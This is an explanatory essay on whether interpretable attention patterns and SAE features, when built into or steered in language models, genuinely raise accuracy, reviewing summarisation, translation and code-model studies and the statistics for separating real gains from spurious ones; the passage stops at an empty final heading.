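# Do interpretable patterns found by people improve model accuracy, and how can a real gain be told from a spurious one?

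## What is being claimed when a pattern improves a model

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained machine learning model. Engineers choose a neural network's training data and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following. Training produces a very large set of unlabeled numbers, and interpretability researchers look for regularities in them that a person can put into words. Such a regularity is called an interpretable pattern, for example "this part of the model links each word to earlier copies of the same word".

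Much interpretability research aims at understanding for its own sake, or at safety. In some of it, researchers find a pattern, change the model so that it follows the pattern more strictly (or stops following it), and report a higher score on some test. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should judge itself by practical results of this sort, but concedes that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat simpler alternatives. Such evidence is hard to get partly because a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the pattern.

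### The parts of a language model

*Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that summarises a news article by selecting its most representative sentences. When processing the word "photo", one part of the model used information mostly from other occurrences of "photo" in the same article.

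A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an identity number, so every "photo" in the article enters the model as the same number. The model then converts that number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so the vector for "photo" gradually picks up information about the surrounding sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this running total, called the residual stream, to a shared memory, because layers add to it rather than replacing it. In a standard layer, the new vector equals the old vector plus the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP, a block that works on each position separately (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

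An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes attention weights that add up to 1, one for every token it can draw on, and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. In the head that Li and colleagues noticed, most of the weight for "photo" went to the other copies of "photo".

Activations are all the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text. They change from article to article, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. (Parameters also go by the name of "weights", which is confusing: attention weights are activations, since the head computes them afresh for every text.)

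A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of many components, only a few of which are active at once. Each component is called an SAE feature and has its own direction in activation space. For example, one feature might become active wherever an article discusses photography, whether the word is "photo" or "camera". A head is part of the architecture, so it certainly exists, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a feature as a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses.

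Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write the steered activation as x + (α·m)·v, where x is the original activation, v the feature's direction, m a typical size for that feature and α the strength chosen by the researcher. Steering with the photography feature would make the activations passed to later layers slightly more like those for a sentence about photography, whatever the input sentence is about.

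In ablation, the opposite kind of intervention, researchers set a head, feature or direction to zero, or to its average value, and see what changes. If the summaries get worse when the "photo" head is ablated, the head was doing something useful. Sometimes they get better. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off selected heads raised a code-completion model's accuracy, but switching off too many left it unable to produce any correct answer.

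### Four claims in one

The sentence "this pattern improves the model" packs together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Presence: the pattern exists in the model's internals or behaviour.
2. Use: the model relies on the pattern to produce its output.
3. Gain: changing the model in line with the pattern raises its score on unseen data.
4. Cause: the content of the pattern produces the rise, and not some side effect of the change.

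The easiest claim to show is that a pattern is present in the model. For a rule about attention, researchers can compute the share of a head's attention that falls on token pairs that satisfy the rule, as Li and colleagues did. For other kinds of information, they usually train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property such as grammatical role from the model's activations.

A model can contain a pattern without using it. For example, an attention head may link one "photo" to another, but if no later layer uses the head's output, the summary would be the same without it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites earlier experiments in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's task did not require. Attention weights need similar caution because they do not always correspond to the inputs that matter for the output, according to work reviewed in *Attention mechanisms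 in neural networks* (2026).

Researchers test whether a model uses information by removing it and measuring how performance on the task changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out a series of checks. For the summariser, these would be that the activations contain information about repeated words, that summaries get worse when researchers remove that information, that they get worse by more than when researchers remove the same amount of random information, and that they recover when researchers put the information back. A negative result is harder to interpret. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), performance on a reasoning task hardly changed after researchers removed features that the task depended on by design. The paper suggests that the procedure most likely removed too little. Other components can also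 compensate for the missing one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

A model can use a pattern and still gain nothing when engineers enforce it, perhaps because it already follows the pattern as far as is useful. Li and colleagues found the "photo" pattern in heads that mattered for their summariser. When they built only this pattern into a smaller model, its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 0.03 from a base of 40.50. That rise is no larger than the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Building in both this pattern and a second one, which confines attention to the same sentence, raised the score by 0.84. Whether a pattern helps can therefore depend on what else is built into the model with it.

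Steering shows the same gap between understanding and improvement. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each on how well its features could be described in words and how well they steered the model. The two rankings agreed only weakly. Their Kendall coefficient was about 0.30, which means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering roughly 65% of the time. When the researchers kept only the features with the largest effect on the model's next word, the correlation disappeared. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that even a causally confirmed mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

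Finally, a gain can be real even if the pattern caused only part of it, or none. Li and colleagues also added new attention heads carrying their patterns to a full-sized summariser, and compared it with a version that had the same new heads but no patterns. On NYT-50, a collection of news articles not used to find the patterns, the score rose from 48.37 to 48.56 with the plain heads and to 48.74 with the patterned ones, so about half of the total rise of 0.37 came from the extra heads. On CNN/DM, the collection in which they had found the patterns, the plain heads contributed only 0.01 of a rise of 0.25. Even there, the comparison does not show whether the content of the patterns mattered, because an arbitrary restriction on the new heads might have helped too. A matched random control would test that.

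A starker case comes from the neighbouring field of training models to reason. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Alibaba's Qwen models. The effect comes from the Qwen models' earlier training and does not appear in the Llama and OLMo families. A researcher who trained a Qwen model with a meaningful signal and saw its score rise could easily have attributed the gain to the signal's meaning.

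Gain and cause can hold without presence or use. For example, engineers could raise a model's score by building in a rule that nobody had ever observed in a model. But then looking inside the model would have contributed nothing beyond what a good guess could supply. The case for interpretability as a way to improve models seems to need all four claims.

### Three kinds of gain

"Improves" is also ambiguous. It most often means higher accuracy on new data that resemble the training data, such as other articles from the same news sites.

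A different and often more valuable gain is higher accuracy on out-of-distribution data, whose statistics differ from those of the training data. Accuracy on the two kinds of data can move in opposite directions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that triggers the masculine form could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data can't show which. Given a female doctor, the neuron would trigger the masculine form in the first case but not in the second. In real datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, models could often predict the answer from only one of the two sentences. A change that strengthened such a shortcut would raise the score on familiar data and probably lower it elsewhere.

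The remaining kind of improvement is equal accuracy with less computation. When Li and colleagues put their patterns into every attention head of a small model, the patterns ruled out about 86% of the token pairs the model would otherwise compare. The model's scores also rose, but the change would have been worthwhile even if they had stayed the same. The 86% figure measures operations avoided, and the time saved on actual hardware may be smaller.

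### Unseen data and the standard error

Researchers normally divide their examples into training, validation and test sets. The model learns its parameters from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to make choices, such as when to stop training or how strongly to steer. They don't use the test set until those choices are final, and only the test score counts as evidence of a gain.

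Work on patterns adds a complication because a person has to look at some examples to find the pattern, and these discovery data may come from any of the sets. Li and colleagues looked at five randomly chosen validation examples for each task, then checked the patterns on the whole validation set. Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength on five of them and scored it on the other five. Scoring it on the same five would have made it look better than it was.

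Even a clean test score is only an estimate, since a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how far the score would typically move. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as independent draws from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, and each answer is simply right or wrong, then

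standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 70% correct on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 67.2% to 72.8%. For 8 correct answers out of 30 (26.7%), the standard error is 8.1 points, so the interval runs from about 11% to 42%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions.

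The formula is unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and found that, at 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is about 14% to 44% for a score of 8 out of 30.

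Suppose a pattern raises accuracy from 70% to 72% on 1,000 questions. Both scores have sampling error, so if the two models answered separate sets of questions, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.0 points, as large as the gain itself. Usually both models answer the same questions, and comparing them question by question reduces the error. On a test of 30 questions, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, so a gain of that size is very weak evidence that the pattern helps.

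The American mathematics competition AIME, a popular test of reasoning models, has 30 questions. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows one model's accuracy on it ranging from 30% to 70% between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the small tests. They also re-evaluated several small models whose AIME scores had reportedly improved with further training, and found that the gains fell within the original model's own range of variation. Those seeds affected only how a finished model generated its answers. Retraining the model with a different seed can add further variation, which the formula leaves out.

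### Where spurious gains come from

A spurious gain is a higher score that would vanish on new data, or that the content of the pattern did not cause. It has four main sources. Selection inflates a score when researchers try many heads, patterns, strengths or checkpoints and report the best, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck. Chance can raise the score even when researchers try only one change, if the test is short or they train and run each version only once. Extra capacity raises it when the change adds parameters or computation that would have helped with any pattern. Regularisation raises it when the change restricts or disturbs the model enough to keep it from memorising quirks of the training data, which an arbitrary restriction might have done equally well.

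## Building observed attention patterns into a model

The most direct test of a pattern is to write it into a model as a rule, train the model, and compare it with one trained without the rule. The summarisation study by Li and colleagues is a useful example because it covers every step, from a person reading attention weights to scoring the model on unseen articles. Li and colleagues presented it in December 2022 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, so its models are small and old by present standards.

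Besides summarisation, the study covers topic segmentation, in which a model decides whether a new topic starts at a possible boundary in a Wikipedia article.

### From attention weights to a rule

For each task, the researchers started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it further on that task. BERT has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. That is too many for a person to read, so the researchers first ranked the heads by estimating how much the model's error on the validation set depends on each one. They based the estimates on gradients, which measure how the error responds to small changes in a head's parameters. This takes much less computation than ablating the heads one at a time.

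A person then looked at the three highest-ranked heads in each layer on five random validation examples per task. This took less than an hour per task and covered fewer than half of the tokens in each example.

Li and colleagues count a pattern as interpretable only if a person can state it as a predicate, a condition that is either true or false for any pair of tokens. This definition includes "these two tokens are the same word" but excludes "this head deals with the tone of the article."

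Five examples can easily mislead, so they checked each candidate on the whole validation set. Their measure is the global relevance of a pattern P for a head h:

GR(P, h) = (1/|X|) · Σₓ [ (1/|x|) · Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · 1(P(xᵢ, xⱼ)) ]

Here X is the set of validation examples, |x| is the number of tokens in example x, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that head h gives to token j when processing token i. The last factor is 1 if the pair (i, j) satisfies P and 0 otherwise. Since each token's weights add up to 1, GR is the average share of the head's attention that falls on pairs satisfying P.

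If full stops are ignored, the text "Museums buy photos. Visitors love photos." has six tokens, one per word. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each word a weight of 1/6. Its GR is 0.50 for "same sentence", because half of all pairs lie within one sentence, but only 0.14 for "previous word". A pattern can therefore have a high GR simply because it holds for many pairs. This is presumably why the researchers did not use a fixed threshold. They kept a pattern if at least one head had a GR more than three standard deviations above the mean of all the heads, though among 144 heads one may pass this test by chance.

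When applied to repeated words, the formula also counts a token as the "same word" as itself, so a head in which every word attended only to itself would score as high as one that linked the two copies of "photos".

### The patterns and how a mask works

Three kinds of pattern passed, and the same three appeared in both tasks, in over half of the important heads. In the matching-token pattern, a repeated word attends to its own copies. In the same-sentence pattern, which was most common in the middle and upper layers, words attend only within their own sentence. (In topic segmentation the unit is the stretch of text on one side of the possible boundary.) In the neighbour pattern, found in the lower layers, a word attends to the word just before it or just after it. Li and colleagues built these two versions in separately, which makes four rules in all. Applied to the six-word text, the rules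 work like this:

| Rule | What the first "photos" can attend to | Share of all pairs ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Matching token | both copies of "photos" | 22% |
| Same sentence | "museums", "buy", "photos" | 50% |
| Previous word | "buy" | 86% |
| Next word | "visitors" | 86% |

The matching-token rule excludes few pairs here because it leaves words that occur only once, such as "museums", free to attend anywhere.

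The researchers enforced the matching-token and same-sentence rules with a mask. An attention head computes a raw score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax function then turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. Before softmax is applied, the mask adds minus infinity to the score of every forbidden pair, so that the pair's weight is exactly zero.

Suppose that without a mask the first "photos" would give these weights:

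- museums 0.10
- buy 0.40
- photos (itself) 0.15
- visitors 0.05
- love 0.25
- photos (the second copy) 0.05

The matching-token mask removes everything except the two copies of "photos", and their weights increase proportionally to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they add up to 1. The head can still learn how to divide its attention between the copies, but it can no longer attend to "buy".

Each neighbour rule allows only one token, so there is nothing to learn. The researchers fixed that token's weight at 1, which saves computing it.

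They left out heads that attended to punctuation or to special marker tokens, because these heads ranked low. They also had to leave out some high-ranking heads that showed no pattern a person could describe, so the rules capture only part of what the important heads were doing.

### The scores

Li and colleagues then trained small models from scratch, each with 6 layers of 8 heads. In each layer, either four heads carried one rule each and the other four were free, or all eight carried rules. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted boundaries that are real, and recall is the share of real boundaries that the model finds.

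| Data | Measure | No rules | Rules in 4 of 8 heads | Rules in all 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM (news) | ROUGE-1 | 40.50 | 41.42 | 41.37 |
| NYT-50 (news) | ROUGE-1 | 45.86 | 47.11 | 47.17 |
| WikiSection (Wikipedia) | F1 | 0.671 | 0.727 | 0.714 |
| Wiki-727K (Wikipedia) | F1 | 0.353 | 0.421 | 0.395 |

Across random seeds, the standard deviation was about 0.03 for ROUGE and 0.002 for F1, so retraining noise can't explain rises of 0.92 and 0.056. The rises also matter in practice. The full BERT summariser in which the researchers found the patterns scored 42.33 on CNN/DM and 48.37 on NYT-50. The rules took only about an hour to find, and on both collections they closed about half of the gap between the small model and the extensively pretrained BERT.

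The researchers found the patterns using only CNN/DM and WikiSection. The gains on NYT-50 and Wiki-727K show that the patterns also help on other datasets. Because the researchers trained new models on each dataset, these gains are not evidence that a trained model performs better on unfamiliar text.

The rules did not always help, although the paper claims that even the most heavily restricted models beat the plain ones in all settings. On Wiki-727K, a plain model with 12 heads per layer that started with BERT's word vectors had an F1 of 0.511. F1 rose to 0.520 with rules in 4 heads but fell to 0.473 with rules in all 12. In the 8-head model, precision on Wiki-727K fell from 0.647 to 0.624 when four heads had rules, although the paper reports improvement on every metric in topic segmentation. F1 rose in that model only because recall increased from 0.243 to 0.318.

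BERT's word vectors reduced the benefit of the rules on three of the four collections. On Wiki-727K, the gain from rules in 4 of 12 heads shrank from 0.081 to 0.009. A likely reason is that the rules supply something a model can also learn from more training data, so they would help less if the model has already had that data.

### Which pattern does the work

To separate the effects of the patterns, the researchers trained the 8-head model with each combination of them. They scored the summaries with and without trigram blocking, a common filter that skips a sentence if it repeats three consecutive words already in the summary. The table shows changes from the plain model.

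| Patterns built in | ROUGE-1, no filter | ROUGE-1, with filter | F1, WikiSection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching token | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.051 |
| Same sentence | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.000 |
| Neighbours | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.002 |
| Matching token and same sentence | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.047 |
| All | +0.92 | +0.86 | +0.056 |

Without the filter, the matching-token and same-sentence patterns are valuable when combined, though either alone adds almost nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that the combination lets the model score a sentence by how often its words occur in the article, much like the word-weighting method TF-IDF. The matching-token heads would detect that a word such as "photos" is frequent, and the same-sentence heads would collect this information across the sentence.

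The other columns complicate this explanation. With the filter, the separate gains add up to 0.87 and the joint gain is 0.84, so combining the patterns no longer adds anything beyond their separate gains. The effect of combining them clearly depends on the filter, but the reason is a guess. Perhaps the matching-token pattern alone makes the model choose sentences that tend to repeat one another because they are full of the article's most frequent words. The filter would then remove the repetition that the same-sentence pattern otherwise helps to avoid. In topic segmentation, the matching-token pattern alone accounts for 0.051 of the total gain of 0.056.

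Most of the benefit seems to come from one pattern, so it is imprecise to say that "the patterns improve the model". The neighbour patterns, which are probably the easiest to spot in a picture of attention weights, slightly hurt the summariser when used alone.

### Adding patterns to a pretrained model

A model that is already good is harder to improve. Li and colleagues added four new heads to each of the 12 layers of the full BERT summariser. On CNN/DM, the score went from 42.33 to 42.34 with plain heads and to 42.58 with heads that had the rules built in. On NYT-50, as described earlier, the plain heads alone accounted for about half of the total gain.

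The trigram filter also changes that division. With it, the NYT-50 scores are 47.58, 47.78 and 48.25, so the plain heads supply less than a third of the gain. On CNN/DM, the rules add only 0.11 to what the plain heads achieve, compared with 0.24 without the filter. (The appendix text mistakenly describes the filter as increasing the patterns' benefit on CNN/DM and reducing it on NYT-50.) The rules help in both cases, but their share of the improvement depends on whether the filter is used.

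The plain heads are also a weaker control than they seem. By the researchers' own measure, the heads with rules were about a hundred times more important than the heads without them, so the model with plain heads made little use of its extra capacity. A head with an arbitrary rule might have affected the model's output more and so been a better control.

### How well the study rules out a spurious gain

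Selection is a minor concern because the reported scores come from separate test sets, with 11,490 articles for CNN/DM and 17,223 for NYT-50. The researchers used the validation set to rank the heads, find the patterns, measure their relevance, and choose the three best of the 50 checkpoints saved during each summariser's training. They chose the plain models' checkpoints in the same way, and they did not search extensively for the best layers in which to place the rules.

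The small models' scores varied little between seeds, so chance is not a serious worry for them. For the pretrained summariser, Li and colleagues report 99% confidence from a bootstrap test, which draws many new samples of documents from the test set and counts how often the patterned model still wins. The test uses the same trained models throughout, so it accounts for the choice of test documents but not for variation between training runs. The paper reports that variation only for the small models. If the pretrained summariser's score varies as little as theirs, which it probably does, the gain of 0.24 is about six times the noise in a comparison of two runs.

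Extra capacity can't explain the gains in the small models, because a mask adds no parameters. More capacity also seems to help these models little, since going from 8 plain heads to 12 raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DM by only 0.03.

Regularisation could still explain the gain. The study lacks the obvious control, a random mask that rules out as many pairs as the real one. This omission matters because Li and colleagues themselves cite work in which random attention matrices performed about as well as learned attention.

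The ablations suggest that the content of the rules matters. If any restriction were enough, the neighbour rules should help most because they exclude nearly every pair, but they lowered the summariser's score. The same-sentence rule is also strict, and alone it did not help topic segmentation. The matching-token rule might still work as well when paired with a random rule as it does with the same-sentence rule, at least when there is no filter.

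### Fixed patterns in machine translation

Two groups had tried a similar approach with simpler patterns in 2020. Earlier studies of translation models had found that many heads attend to a fixed position, such as the previous word, whatever the words are, so the model may not need to learn those heads.

In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) replaced seven of the eight attention heads in every encoder layer with fixed patterns and left one head to learn. The encoder is the half of the model that reads the source sentence. Three of the patterns put all the weight on the current, previous or next word, and the other four spread it over a longer stretch. The pattern for earlier context covers every word from the start of the sentence to the one two places back, with weights that grow as the cube of the word's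 position. For the fifth word of a sentence, the first three words get weights of 1/36, 8/36 and 27/36.

They compared this model with one in which all eight heads learn and one that has only a single learned head. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Only the last two rows share a test set, so scores in the other rows can be compared only within the same row.

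| Translation into English from | Training sentences | 8 learned heads | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 1 learned head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 90,000 | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 |
| Vietnamese | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |
| German | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
| German | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
| German | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 |

The fixed patterns raised scores by two or three points when there was little training data, but lowered them slightly when there were millions of sentences. This is consistent with the idea that a built-in pattern gives the model something useful it would otherwise need data to learn. With enough data, the model can learn it anyway, and the fixed pattern only restricts it. However, regularisation would produce a similar trend, because memorisation is also worst when data are scarce.

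Removing the fixed heads and leaving a single learned head lowers every score, so the fixed patterns contribute something. But the comparison with eight learned heads depends on how well the researchers tuned that baseline. Raganato and colleagues quote an earlier, heavily tuned system without fixed patterns that scored 33.60 on the small German dataset and 10.37 on the Korean one, higher than their own best results. Careful tuning therefore raised scores more than the patterns did, and the patterns might have added less to a well-tuned model.

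As in the summariser, a few of the fixed patterns accounted for nearly all of the effect on the score. When the researchers switched off one pattern at a time, most made little difference. In the full-depth German–English models, removing the "previous word" heads lowered the score by about 3 points, while removing the "current word" heads changed it by at most 0.12.

You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, also fixed the attention heads in the decoder, the half of the model that produces the translation. Each head used a bell curve centred on the previous, current or next word, with weights of roughly 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05 over five neighbouring words. The score fell by 0.1 to 1.2 points in six of eight tests and rose in the other two, by 0.3 for English to German and 0.4 for German to English.

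Those two rises came from the dataset on which You et al. had searched for the best arrangement of heads, and the English-to-German score was measured on the same development data they used in the search. They kept that arrangement unchanged for every other dataset, and there the gain disappeared, so it looks like a small selection artefact. They don't present it as an improvement, and claim only that fixed attention does almost as well as learned attention.

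Their search also provides a control that Li and colleagues lack. The model scored 27.4 when all heads in the lowest and highest layers centred on the previous word, and 30.3 with the best arrangement, in which different heads centred on different words. Both arrangements have the same number of parameters and equally narrow bell curves, so the difference of nearly three points must come from where the heads attend.

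When You and colleagues also fixed the cross-attention heads, which the decoder uses to draw on the source sentence, the English-to-German score fell from 30.3 to 21.1. The relevant source word can be almost anywhere, so no rule based on position can find it. Restoring one learned cross-attention head brought the score back to about 28.

### Recent versions

The closest recent work mostly finds patterns by automatic measurement instead of human inspection. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), researchers train a model normally for a while, run it on calibration texts, and measure where its heads attend. They then replace the attention of selected heads with fixed patterns built from those measurements and resume training. These heads no longer need the parameters that computed their attention weights, but they can still learn what information to pass on.

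The procedure works even when no one can describe the pattern, and it can cover far more heads than a person could inspect. But a fixed pattern is the same for every text. It can represent "attend to the previous word" but not "attend to other copies of this word", because the positions of the copies vary between texts. A fixed pattern therefore can't represent the pattern that contributed most in Li and colleagues' study.

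*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) starts from a mathematical analysis of what models can compute with attention limited to nearby words. It also reports experiments on language models trained from scratch, in which all, half or none of the heads have this limit. The windows range from 1 to 256 tokens, and nothing else changes between runs. The paper reports the spread across repeated runs, which makes the comparison cleaner than most. But the models have the size and design of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and the limit comes from theory rather than from looking inside a model.

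*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* also uses observed patterns, but it uses a second neural network to find them. It reports that intervening on an already trained code model while it runs improved next-token accuracy by up to 13.6%, which is a different test from training a model with the pattern built in. Repeating Li and colleagues' full procedure on a current large model would be expensive because each comparison requires new training runs, and none of these studies does so.

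### When a readable pattern is irrelevant

All these methods assume that a head's attention pattern is a clue to how the model solves its task. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption can fail even on a very simple task.

They trained small models on Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types. For example, "({})" is valid and "({)}" is not. The textbook way to predict the next closing bracket is to keep a list of the brackets still open and close the most recent one. An attention head could do this visibly by putting most of its attention on the last bracket still open, and earlier researchers had reported heads that did so.

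Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer model doesn't need such a head. It only needs the contributions of a matched pair to cancel out. Suppose that the first layer has worked out the type and nesting depth of each bracket. The second layer can then represent an opening bracket by some vector v, specific to its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket by −v. After "({}", the sum is

v(round, depth 1) + v(curly, depth 2) − v(curly, depth 2) = v(round, depth 1).

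Matched brackets cancel in the sum, leaving only the unclosed round bracket, so the model can rule out a closing curly bracket. The head that computes this sum can give every earlier bracket the same weight. A plot of its attention would then be uniformly grey, and a person looking for patterns would overlook it, even though the head is doing what the task requires.

Uneven attention works too, as long as the vectors compensate for it. In general, the difference between a head's raw scores for an opening bracket and for its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket the model is processing. Very many attention patterns satisfy this condition, and most have no obvious connection with nesting.

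Trained models do end up with different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points and measured how much their patterns differed. The average difference was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns, even though the models were at least 97% accurate. Most of the patterns did not single out the last open bracket. Someone who inspected only one of these models could have mistaken an accident of its training run for the solution to the task.

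Li and colleagues checked whether attention patterns vary with the seed and found almost no difference between three versions of their summariser. But all three started from the same pretrained BERT and would have inherited its patterns, so the check is weak evidence about the patterns in a BERT trained from a different starting point.

An attention pattern can also be easy to describe but irrelevant to the model's task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, and it reached over 96% accuracy. Some of its heads had easily described patterns, such as attending only to closing brackets, but these patterns have nothing to do with copying. The residual stream already carries each token from the bottom of the model to the top, so the model can copy a sequence without moving information between positions.

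This is why Li and colleagues ranked the heads by importance before inspecting them. But the ranking depends on how importance is defined. Wen and colleagues compare two earlier studies that seem to disagree. In the first, researchers disabled single heads without changing the rest of the model, and the most important heads tended not to be interpretable. In the second, researchers removed heads gradually while the remaining ones adapted, and most of the heads that survived had a recognisable function. Li and colleagues' gradient measure is closer to the first study's method, because it treats all other heads as fixed.

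An irrelevant pattern does not invalidate the summariser's gains, because those were measured by retraining models and scoring them on a test set. But if someone sees a pattern in an attention head and builds it into a model without further checks, the result is more likely to be disappointing if the pattern is irrelevant.

Wen and colleagues also improved their own models, using the cancellation condition instead of a visible pattern. A pair of brackets that has already closed should not affect later predictions, so they put extra matched brackets in front of the training sequences and penalised the model whenever its later predictions changed. Models trained the ordinary way on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500. Models trained with the penalty came closer to satisfying the condition and were more accurate on the long sequences.

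## Steering or switching off parts of a trained model

Building a pattern into a model takes a new training run for every comparison. Changing a trained model while it runs takes much less compute. Researchers keep the parameters fixed and alter only some of the activations that pass between layers, so they can try hundreds of changes on one model. Trying so many makes it easier to find changes that help, as well as changes that only appear to help.

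### The operations

In steering, researchers replace the residual-stream vector x with x + α·d, where d is the chosen direction and α the strength.

To switch off an attention head, researchers leave its output out of the sum that the layer adds to the residual stream. If o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of the heads, the attention part of a layer computes

x′ = x + g₁·o₁ + g₂·o₂ + …

where every g normally equals 1. Setting g₂ to 0 removes the second head.

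Researchers can remove an SAE feature in a similar way. If the feature's direction is d and its activation at a given position is z, they subtract z·d. Nothing changes at positions where the feature is inactive.

"Amplifying" a feature sounds like the reverse of removing it, but it usually isn't. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, amplify a feature with the formula

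x′ = x + γ·f_max·d,

where f_max is the feature's largest activation in a sample of text and γ is the strength. The formula adds the same amount at every position, whether or not the feature was active there. Suppose that a feature's largest activation is 10. With γ = 2, steering adds 20 units of the feature everywhere. Doubling the feature would add 4 units where its activation was 4 and nothing where it was 0. The steered model therefore has to work with activations well outside the range that ordinary text produces.

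To steer a model, researchers choose the layer, the direction, the strength and the token positions. Galichin and colleagues steered at layer 19, about 60% of the way through their model, using an SAE with 65,536 directions, and tried strengths from 1 to 8. To switch off heads, researchers choose which ones and how many. A model with 1,920 heads has more than 1.8 million pairs of heads. Any gain they report is for one combination of these choices, and they needed some data to pick it.

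### Switching off heads in a code model

The gain of up to 13.6% in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* comes from switching off attention heads. The study tests how well the StarCoder2 code models, which have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, predict the next token in Java files.

For a text of 256 tokens, the attention weights of one head form a 256 by 256 grid, which the researchers treated as a picture. They trained a vision model to fill in such pictures when half of each was hidden, and the model learned to summarise a picture in 512 numbers. They used these summaries to group each head's pictures into clusters of similar patterns. Some clusters had shapes that people had described before, such as the diagonal stripes of heads that detect earlier repetitions. Others had nested squares that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had documented.

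They then trained a classifier to predict whether StarCoder2's next token would be correct, based only on which cluster each head's pattern fell into. StarCoder2 was correct in half of the examples, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored between 55% and 60% on tasks such as completing a string, and just over 70% when the 15-billion-parameter model had to predict the end of a line. To measure how much each head contributed, they computed its SHAP value, which is the amount by which its cluster shifts the classifier's prediction towards "correct" or "incorrect".

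Finally, they switched off between 1 and 800 heads at a time, choosing them either at random or by SHAP value (highest, lowest or near zero). They tested each version on 1,000 predictions that the original model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The score is the number of wrong predictions corrected minus the number of right ones that became wrong. The best score was 271, for the 15-billion-parameter model on line endings. Dividing by 2,000 gives the 13.6%. On strings, the best score was 112, or 5.6%.

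Chance can't explain a score of 271, because its standard error is probably around 15 to 17. The result also depended on which heads the researchers switched off, since accuracy gradually declined when they switched off random ones. Li and colleagues had no such control for their summariser.

The meaning of the patterns may not explain much of the gain. Accuracy rose when the researchers removed a few heads whose patterns signalled errors, but also when they removed a few whose patterns signalled correct predictions. If the classifier revealed which heads help the model, removing the second group should have lowered accuracy. The paper suggests that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads resolves the competition, but adds that this needs more research.

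The best result may have a simpler explanation. In the line-ending task, the correct answer is apparently always the end of a line, so any change that made the model end lines more readily would correct many errors, even if the model understood the code no better. Such a change would also cause new errors in the middle of lines. Testing the same change at positions where the line continues would show whether this explains the result.

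The paper's description of the experiment does not specify whether the 2,000 prompts were separate from those used to train the classifier. Overlap would matter less than usual, because the researchers chose heads by how well they predicted correctness, not by the effect of removing them. But the 271 is the best result from tests with many different numbers of heads, across three models and ten tasks, so it is probably a little too high.

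### What the gain would be in normal use

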